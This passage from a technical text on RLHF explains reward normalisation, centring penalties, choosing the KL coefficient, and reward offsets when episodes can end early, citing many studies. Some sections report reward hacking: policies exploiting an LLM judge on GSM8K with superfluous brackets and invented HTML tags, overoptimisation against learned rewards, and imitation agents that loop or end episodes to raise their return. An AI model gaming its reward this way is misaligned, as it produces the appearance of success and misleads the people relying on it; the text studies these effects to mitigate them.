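More recent open recipes vary. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code for language models still uses the frozen method, taking the mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to questions from many subjects, instead standardises over each training batch and sets the batch's rewards to zero if they are all equal. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues standardised over the responses to each prompt, even when they trained with PPO.

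Rescaling the reward does not always make a visible difference. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), PPO training followed much the same course with and without reward scaling. One likely reason is that PPO in those experiments also standardised the advantages. This cancels a constant factor in the reward unless something else in the objective, such as the KL penalty, has a fixed size.

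### Centring during reward-model training

An engineer can also set the zero point while the reward model is still learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair,

η · ( r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r) )²,

with a small positive weight η. They wanted to combine the scores of several reward models by taking the median or the minimum, which makes no sense if each model has its own per-prompt offsets. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised. To act as a penalty it has to be subtracted there, or added to a loss.)

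The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for every offset c(x), so the penalty alone determines the offset. Adding c(x) to both scores changes their sum by 2c(x), so the penalty brings the sum to zero when c(x) is minus the average of the two scores. For example, scores of 9 and 7 become 1 and −1, which keeps the gap between them at 2.

When each prompt has more than two responses, the penalty also reduces the spread. Summed over all pairs of N responses, it is

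Σ_{i<j} (r_i + r_j)² = (Σ r_i)² + (N − 2) · Σ r_i².

The first term is zero when the scores average zero, but the second is zero only when every score is zero, so it reduces their spread. For four responses with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which are already centred, the penalty averages 0.067 per pair at η = 0.01. If the data rank the responses in that order, the average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.070, so the penalty is almost as large as the loss. Anyone who uses the penalty on such data should measure the within-prompt spread again afterwards.

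TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes this penalty as an option. The *TRL documentation* uses 0.01 as its example weight and leaves the option off by default. The penalty centres scores using the responses in the reward model's training pairs, and this centre stays fixed as the policy improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the option as subtracting the current policy's average score on each prompt, which is a different operation. *BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for reward models that handle both images and text, tested weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default settings.

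Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a looser penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. For a batch of B pairs, it averages all 2B scores first and then squares the result:

λ · ( (1/2B) · Σ r )².

Offsets of +5 on one prompt and −5 on another cancel out, so the penalty controls the average offset across prompts but barely constrains the offset on any single prompt.

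The researchers trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs of responses, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true judge. They tested the models on new prompts, on responses from four language models that had not contributed to the training data, and on both together. In the last test, with λ = 0.001, the rank correlation with the judge rose from 0.507 to 0.521 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but hardly changed (0.5566 to 0.5573) for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hong and colleagues report larger gains for larger models in each family.

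They also trained 8-billion-parameter models on a stronger dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the two responses in a hard pair differ only subtly. The table gives the percentage of pairs the models ranked correctly.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
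| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on easy pairs and raised it on hard ones, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. This may be a net benefit, since RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well the trained policy performs. Hong and colleagues did not train the λ = 0 model, which is a public release, so other differences in training could contribute to the changes. However, the model with the smallest penalty has nearly the same scores as the λ = 0 model.

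Finally, the researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the public reward model and another on their own regularised model with λ = 0.001, using β = 0.05 for both. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 2.59% before reinforcement learning, 8.41% with the public reward model and 9.02% with the regularised one. The gain of 0.6 points over the public model is small, but the responses were also 39% shorter.

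The new zero point can't explain these results, because the policies were trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, as here, only the difference between their scores affects training. The regularised reward model must therefore rank some responses differently or put gaps of a different size between their scores. At a fixed β, the size of these gaps changes how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy.

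Hong and colleagues attribute the benefit to the penalty restraining extreme scores. They say its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own score, but differentiating their formula gives every response in the batch the same gradient, proportional to the batch's average score. A penalty on the average squared score would have the gradient they describe. Either their code differs from the printed formula or the benefit has some other cause.

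### Total spread and within-prompt spread

The standard deviation s in the basic procedure mixes two sources of variation. The total variance of the scores is the variance of the prompt averages plus the average variance within prompts. In the earlier example, prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3 and responses to one prompt a standard deviation of 0.5, so

s = √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04.

Dividing by 3.04 gives the rewards an overall standard deviation of 1 but leaves a within-prompt spread of only 0.5/3.04 ≈ 0.16. The policy can't choose its prompts, so it learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. An engineer who picks β for rewards with a spread of 1 will get a KL penalty about six times too strong for those within-prompt differences.

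The result also depends on how much the average reward varies between prompts, which the comparisons do not determine. Suppose a second reward model has the same gaps within every prompt, and so the same Bradley-Terry loss, but its prompt averages have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3. Its total spread is 1.12, and standardising leaves a within-prompt spread of 0.45, nearly three times as much as for the first model.

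In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer2 test, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance. Dividing by the total standard deviation would leave within-prompt spreads of 0.60 to 0.81, so they would shrink much less than in the example. Samples from a single policy are probably more alike than the responses in a dataset, though, which would make the spread shrink more.

To fix this, the engineer divides by the within-prompt spread, averaged over the reference set. With two responses per prompt, half the squared difference between their scores estimates the variance for that prompt. The engineer averages these estimates over all prompts and takes the square root. In the example this gives 0.5, so after division the responses to a typical prompt have a spread of 1. The prompt averages then have a standard deviation of 6. A per-prompt zero point removes this variation,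 which a value network would otherwise have to learn. Because all prompts share the same divisor, prompts whose responses differ more keep their larger gaps.

A similar problem arises when a reward model scores each segment of a response separately. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, the mean and spread of these rewards varied with the segment's position. Standardising all segments with one mean and one standard deviation did not produce a good language model, so the researchers instead fitted functions that predict the mean and standard deviation at any position in the response.

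### Frozen and running statistics

Some implementations recompute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards throughout training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes computing them from each new batch of the current policy's responses. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains image generators, keeps a separate running mean and standard deviation for every prompt.

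Running statistics keep the rewards at a steady size without any calibration beforehand, but the same response can receive a different reward at different times. Suppose that on a frozen scale the policy's rewards start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and end with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalising with batch statistics instead would give a logged mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every step, which would hide the policy's progress.

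Batch standardisation also changes the objective. Late in this run, it doubles the gap between two responses with frozen rewards of 2.1 and 1.9, from 0.2 to 0.4. If the gap is an error of the reward model, that error doubles too. Dividing the reward by 0.5 has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the KL penalty weakens as the responses become more alike, often when the policy has already moved far from the reference policy.

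Code can also rescale the rewards without centring them. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an optional step called "whitening" that subtracts the mean of a small batch, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back. Rewards with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 come out with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the offset ten times larger relative to the spread.

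Running statistics make more sense when the reward function keeps changing, as in adversarial imitation. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) points out that value estimates are then based on earlier versions of the reward, which may have been quite different. Its method recalculates the mean and standard deviation after each discriminator update, using the trajectories from that update, and holds them fixed until the next one. Between updates, the policy can still earn more than the average, so the normalised reward reflects its improvement.

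### Retraining the reward model midway

As a policy improves, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, so engineers sometimes collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new random final layer, so the new scores could have a different zero point and spread from the old ones.

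Suppose the current policy's responses average 1.5 under the first reward model. A new model ranks all responses the same way, but its scores are twice the old ones plus 3, so the average logged reward jumps to 6 although the policy has not changed. The value network still predicts about 1.5, which makes the advantages too high by 4.5 on average until the network catches up or a later step centres them. The KL penalty also becomes half as strong relative to the reward differences between responses.

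Standardising again removes the jump. The old model had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference set, so the new one has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on the same responses. The policy's average becomes (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5, as before. The reference set has to stay the same. If the engineer replaces it with samples from the current policy, the average drops to 0 and no longer shows earlier progress. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by always standardising on the original language model's samples.

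A real retrained model will also change some rankings, and agreement on the reference set doesn't guarantee agreement on the policy's current outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Within each group, accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on both the summarisation and the dialogue task. In the summarisation experiments, disagreement grew as the policy trained, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It therefore makes sense to compare the old and new reward models on recent policy samples as well before switching.

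### What to log

Most of the problems above are easy to detect if the log contains the right numbers:

- The mean, total spread and within-prompt spread of the raw scores on the reference set, for every version of the reward model.
- The values of μ and s in use at each step, including running ones.
- The current policy's average reward on the frozen scale, even if the updates use running statistics.
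- The within-prompt spread of the current policy's rewards on the same scale. A steady fall means that the reward model sees less and less difference between the responses.
- The KL divergence from the reference policy, next to the reward. A sudden change in its growth after retraining suggests that the reward's scale has shifted.
- The scores of the old and new reward models on the same stored responses, some from the reference policy and some from the latest one.

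## Setting the KL penalty to match the reward scale

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence, so its value means little unless the reward's scale is also known. The KL penalty is older than RLHF. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces it to work on KL control by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen and colleagues in 2012, which later researchers applied to pretrained language models.

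### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt x, the objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising

E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his book, solves this by defining Z(x) as the sum of π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y. Dividing each term by the sum gives a policy whose probabilities add up to 1:

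π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For any two responses to the same prompt, the formula gives

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β ).

Adding a per-prompt offset c(x) changes the rewards of any two responses to the same prompt equally, so it cancels in their difference. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor a has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by a.

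Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, and one scores higher. The table shows the best policy for several reward gaps and KL coefficients. KL divergence is measured in nats, which means it is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Reward gap | β | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 0.11 |
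| 1 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

Tripling the reward scale moves the policy much further from the reference, and tripling β as well brings it back.

With raw Bradley-Terry scores, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a judge prefers the first response to the second. At β = 1, a policy that starts at 50:50 between the two ends up choosing each as often as the judges do. At β = 0.05, its final odds are the judges' odds raised to the 20th power, so a 55% majority among judges becomes a 98% preference in the policy.

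A smaller β can also make flaws such as flattery more frequent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that this happens when flattery is more common among the reference policy's high-scoring responses than among the rest, because a smaller β favours high-scoring responses more strongly. The paper finds almost no such effect on prompts where the reference policy is confident of its answer whatever the user believes.

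The best policy depends only on r/β, so comparing a model before and after training does not reveal the reward's scale. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the change in a teacher's log-probabilities, which for a fully trained teacher equals r/β minus log Z. The teacher's r and β are both unknown, so no single KL coefficient for the student suits every pair of models.

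### Why published coefficients are hard to compare

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the best human ratings at a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings at both 0 and 2. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to the company's training software, describes 0.01 as light, 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong, but does not give the reward scale to which these labels apply.

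With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If a reward model's scores for good and bad answers differ by only 0.02, the optimal policy at the same β multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 1.5.

The values below are therefore not on a common scale, although most of them look similar.

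| Source | β | How the reward is normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news articles | 0.1 | Standardised on the reference policy's samples |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | 0.03 | Standardised on the reference policy's samples |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.01 to 0.02 | Shifted so that human demonstrations average 0 |
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Standardised within each group |
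| Thinking Machines | 0 by default, 0.05 as a starting point | Centred within each group but not divided |

### Choosing a coefficient

The cheapest method is to start from a coefficient that worked with an earlier reward model and rescale it:

β_new = β_old · s_new / s_old.

Here s is the within-prompt spread, measured for both reward models on the same reference responses. If β = 0.05 suited a model with a spread of 0.5, a new model with a spread of 2 needs β = 0.2 to keep the penalty equally strong relative to the reward. The new model may have different errors, though, and need a different strength. Fixed rewards have to change by the same factor as β. For example, Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place, a value that only makes sense relative to their standardised rewards.

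An adaptive controller avoids the need to know the reward's scale. The engineer chooses a target KL divergence, and the program adjusts β during training to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their rule was

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

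β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1·e_t).

The KL coefficient β rises if the policy has moved too far and falls if it has stayed too close, with clipping limiting each change to 2%. If the reward's scale suddenly triples, β needs at least 56 updates to triple as well. That is a small part of a run of about 1,950 batches, but the policy can drift in the meantime.

The engineer still has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, sets its target at 0.15 nats per token. That would total 3.6 nats over 24 tokens and 150 over a thousand, so a target needs a stated unit as much as β does. The Pixelis controller also uses the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, which, according to the paper, makes it settle faster and overshoot less.

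Adaptive KL controllers can react too late. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO used an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far from the reference that the KL term dominated the reward.

The most informative and most expensive method is a sweep, in which the engineer trains several policies with different coefficients and plots quality against KL divergence. The measure of quality has to come from people or from a separate judge, because the learned reward tends to keep rising as the penalty weakens. Two recent studies included such sweeps:

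- *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three coefficients, and the middle one, 0.03, gave the best final results on all three benchmarks. The researchers changed the weight of their exploration bonus along with β, keeping the product of the two constant, so that the bonus had a comparable effect in each run.
- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested five values between 0.1 and 0.002 on creative writing, with a separate judge model rating the policies as they trained. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairwise verdicts rather than scores, so their β is not a price in units of any reward model's scores.

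Sweeping β also allows a fair comparison of training methods. At one fixed β, a method may appear better simply because it lets the policy move further from the reference policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies β for each method and compares the resulting curves of reward against divergence.

Very different algorithms can optimise the reward by different amounts at the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a divergence of only about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more for a similar gain. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without improving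 the score.

### Dividing by the within-prompt spread

GRPO divides the centred rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation σ(x) and normally keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. Ignoring PPO's clip and treating the group statistics as exact, the objective for one prompt is

E[ (r(x, y) − μ(x)) / σ(x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Multiplying the objective by the positive number σ(x) does not change which policy is best for that prompt, as long as σ(x) stays fixed during the update. The result is

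E[ r(x, y) ] − μ(x) − β·σ(x) · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

In units of the original reward, the coefficient is therefore β·σ(x). Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call this the effective regularisation constant. With β = 0.04, it is 0.08 on a prompt with a spread of 2 and 0.004 on a prompt with a spread of 0.1. An extra 0.1 of reward offsets the penalty for 1.25 nats of divergence on the first prompt and 25 nats on the second. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original reward, where the reward model gives responses similar scores, and some of the small differences between those scores will be errors.

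Multiplying all rewards by 3 also triples σ(x), so the advantages and the best policy stay the same. This makes β easier to reuse with another reward model, but rescaling the reward no longer weakens or strengthens the penalty.

The spread also changes as the policy learns. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the consequences when a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If p is the current probability of a correct answer, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). After the next round of training, assuming that each round reaches its optimum, the probability is

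p_next = σ( ln( p_ref / (1 − p_ref) ) + 1 / ( β·√(p(1 − p) + ε) ) ).

Here σ without an argument x is the logistic function, p_ref is the reference policy's probability of success, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Starting from p_ref = 0.5 with β = 1 and a negligible ε, the policy's probability of success rises to 88%, then 96%, then 99.3%. With the original rewards and the same β, it would rise to 73% and stay there. As with batch standardisation, the penalty weakens as the policy becomes more consistent.

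For each response, GRPO usually adds the penalty π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 to the loss, which is not quite the KL divergence in these formulas. The penalty is a valid estimate of the divergence's value, but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it has the wrong gradient. The correct gradient multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π_ref), whereas GRPO's penalty multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. When a response has become 20 times more likely than under the reference policy, the correct factor is 3.0 and GRPO's is 0.95. When it has become 20 times less likely, the factors are −3.0 and −19. The same β can therefore be too weak for some responses and too strong for others.

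Vojnovic and Yun took this into account and derived the policy at which training with large groups settles:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / ( 1 − (r(x, y) − μ(x)) / (β·σ(x)) ).

The exponential no longer appears, but β·σ(x) is still the effective coefficient. If two answers start at 50:50, the better one ends at 85% with β = 1 and at 99.96% with β = 0.04, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. At β = 0.04, a typical setting, the penalty therefore has almost no influence on where training ends in this example, although it may still affect the path.

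Removing the division also changes the effective penalty. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan trajectories, uses rewards between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. Without the division, the same β is at least twice as strong relative to the reward and can hold back learning. *Plan-R1* therefore multiplies the rewards by a constant to restore the balance without retuning β. Whether to divide by σ(x) at all is a separate question, which also involves how much each prompt contributes to training.

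### Putting the penalty inside the reward

When the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, as PPO normally does, the combined reward for a whole response is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

If the code now standardises R within each group, it divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, so the balance the engineer set between them doesn't change. β is still expressed in units of the original reward, so tripling r without changing β makes the penalty relatively weaker, as in the first table.

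Liu and colleagues prove that the combined form also gives the correct gradient for the KL divergence. They show that a separate loss of half the squared log-ratio, ½·(log(π/π_ref))², has the same gradient if the responses come from the current policy. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss does not work, because its gradient averages to zero and so does not restrain the policy.

*ARES* (2025) argues against combining the two under GRPO, because the penalty adds noise to the advantages. Writing K for the log-ratio, the variance of the combined reward is

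Var(r) + β²·Var(K) − 2β·Cov(r, K).

Early in training, K is only weakly related to the reward, so the variance rises as ARES predicts. Later, the policy makes high-scoring responses more likely, so r and K increase together and the last term reduces the variance. At the optimal policy, R equals β·log Z(x) for every response, so its spread is zero and dividing by it is impossible. Near that point, dividing by the spread magnifies very small differences. Code that standardises the combined reward therefore needs a small constant in the denominator.

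### What the penalty achieves

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to preserve some randomness and, in their writing tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, qualities they had not asked the human judges to assess. More generally, the penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies on the smaller models. As the policies moved away from the reference, the gold score first rose and then fell. In the experiments that varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty coefficient. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping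 early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed penalty with reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply them by exp(k·r/β), and the best policy is the same as with a single reference and a coefficient of β/k.

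In practice the two were not equivalent. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards, and used a gold reward model to compare the results with reference summaries.

| Model | Win rate with a fixed reference | Win rate with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
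| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β did as well as resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference, which has the same theoretical optimum as resetting. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. A run with β = 0.06 and no resets reached about the same learned reward after 1,200 steps as a run with β = 0.3 and resets, but its gold score was much lower. The closed-form optimum therefore doesn't fully predict the result of a real run, which also depends on how training reaches a given reward. They think that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

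The same paper compares training with and without a KL penalty for three kinds of reward. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates on general instructions, and the GSM8K figures are accuracies on school mathematics problems.

| Task and reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
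| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward. It helped on AlpacaFarm even with early stopping, which suggests that early stopping is not always a full substitute. Without the penalty, policies on GSM8K learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. When a rule-based check supplied the reward, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy. The researchers took β from their reward-model experiments instead of tuning it for the mathematics tasks, so a weaker penalty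 might have done less harm. Their own method, which penalises large gradients instead of divergence, beat both alternatives in every row of the results table.

Results like these help explain why many developers now set β to zero when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without the penalty, and Kimi K2 among those that keep it. Liu and colleagues contrast DAPO, a training method that drops the penalty to improve performance, with ProRL, which keeps it for long runs but periodically resets the reference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty does not address the underlying problem of a flawed reward, which a policy near the reference is still optimising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*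 (2026) makes the related point that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not distinguish good directions from bad ones. Both papers propose corrections that focus on the reward's errors.

A KL penalty can still help when rewards are checked automatically. Mroueh cites earlier experiments in which models exploited automatically checked constraints when the penalty was weak. Lambert describes a 2026 study in which divergence on a new task closely predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities (R² = 0.96). Checking answers on the new task would not detect this forgetting. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of an episode. A penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this, but it measured divergence from the recent policy that had generated the data, so it kept individual updates small rather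 than keeping the model close to its starting point.

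## Choosing the offset when episodes can end early or run forever

A constant offset is harmless when a language model gives one response and stops, but for an agent that acts over many steps, its effect depends on how long the episode lasts. Adding b to each of the T rewards in an episode raises the return by

b·(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = b·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or by b·T when γ = 1. If all episodes have the same length, every trajectory gains the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can influence the length, a positive b favours long episodes and a negative b favours short ones.

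Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches its charging station, where the episode ends. It can take a route of 10 steps or one of 50, and γ = 1.

| Constant added | Reward per step | Return, short route | Return, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −10 | −50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

The robot hurries under the first reward, has no preference about speed under the second, and dawdles under the third. All three rewards fit human comparisons between clips of the same length equally well.

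### The reward after the end

Many algorithms train the value estimate for a state towards r + γV(s'), where s' is the next state, and drop the second term when the episode ends. This amounts to assuming that the agent then enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives zero reward there forever. Adding a constant b to the learned reward only before termination therefore changes how ending the episode compares with continuing. If b were also added in the absorbing state, every trajectory would gain b/(1 − γ) whatever its length, and the offset would not change their ranking.

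Designers of robot tasks often use this effect on purpose. In Hopper, a standard simulation of a one-legged robot, the agent receives +1 for every step on which it doesn't fall. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains walking robots, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total offset positive. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns against combining negative rewards with early endings, and suggests using rewards instead of costs by default when episodes can end early.

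The implicit zero can also change behaviour unintentionally. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a policy and can stop the episode. When the code treated a stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the researchers had set the reward for interventions to zero. They instead treat the stop as a truncation, so the episode ends but the update still includes the estimated value of the next state.

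Bonuses can have the same effect. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, adds a reward for acting randomly. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) points out that this bonus shifts the rewards before an episode ends but not after, and proposes either subtracting the bonus's moving average or leaving the bonus out of the reward.

### Survival bias and termination bias

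Adversarial imitation can favour long or short episodes, depending on which formula turns D (the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert) into a reward.

| Reward | Sign | Effect when episodes can end |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Survival bias: the agent gains by prolonging the episode |
| log D | Never positive | Termination bias: the agent gains by ending it |
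| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Depends on how expert-like the agent's steps look |

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrate survival bias with three states: 1, 2 and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and to the goal. For each step, the best possible discriminator sets D to that step's share of the expert's steps, divided by the sum of its shares of the two policies' steps.

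| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping policy's steps | D | −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are

direct path: 0.693 + 0.99·1.099 ≈ 1.78

looping path: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99²·0.693 + 0.99³·1.099 ≈ 2.44.

The agent gets a higher return by looping, even though it earns nothing for the backward step. With these rewards, the direct path gives a higher return only if γ is below about 0.73. The paper prints base-10 logarithms, 0.3 and 0.477, which changes the scale but not the conclusion.

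Looping forever can give an agent a higher return than reaching the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* considers an idealised discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent that turns back just before the goal gives up one reward of R, but then collects R on every second step. The discounted return from this loop is Rγ/(1 − γ²), which is at least R when γ ≥ 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50R.

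Termination bias arises when the agent can end the episode faster than by completing the task. Suppose the expert's route takes 20 steps and the discriminator outputs D = 0.5 for each. Under log D, each step gives a reward of −0.69, and the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is −12.6. Jumping into a nearby pit ends the episode at once. Even if the discriminator assigns only a 1% probability that the jump came from an expert, the jump's reward is −4.6, so the agent jumps because this gives a higher return than the expert's route.

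When the bias suits the task, it can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every pair, which removed all information about the expert, and trained an agent on Hopper with −log(1 − D). The agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, note that standing still also scores about 1,000 on Hopper, so the agent may have learned little more than how to stay upright.

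*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tasks that expose the bias. In both, the agent can end the episode early or continue to the time limit. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. A third implementation succeeded on the −1 task and failed on the +1 task.

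According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation algorithms, tests with variable episode lengths can be deeply misleading, because in some popular environments an algorithm can solve the task by learning only the sign of the reward. The library therefore raises an error by default if someone tries to train GAIL on episodes of variable length.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

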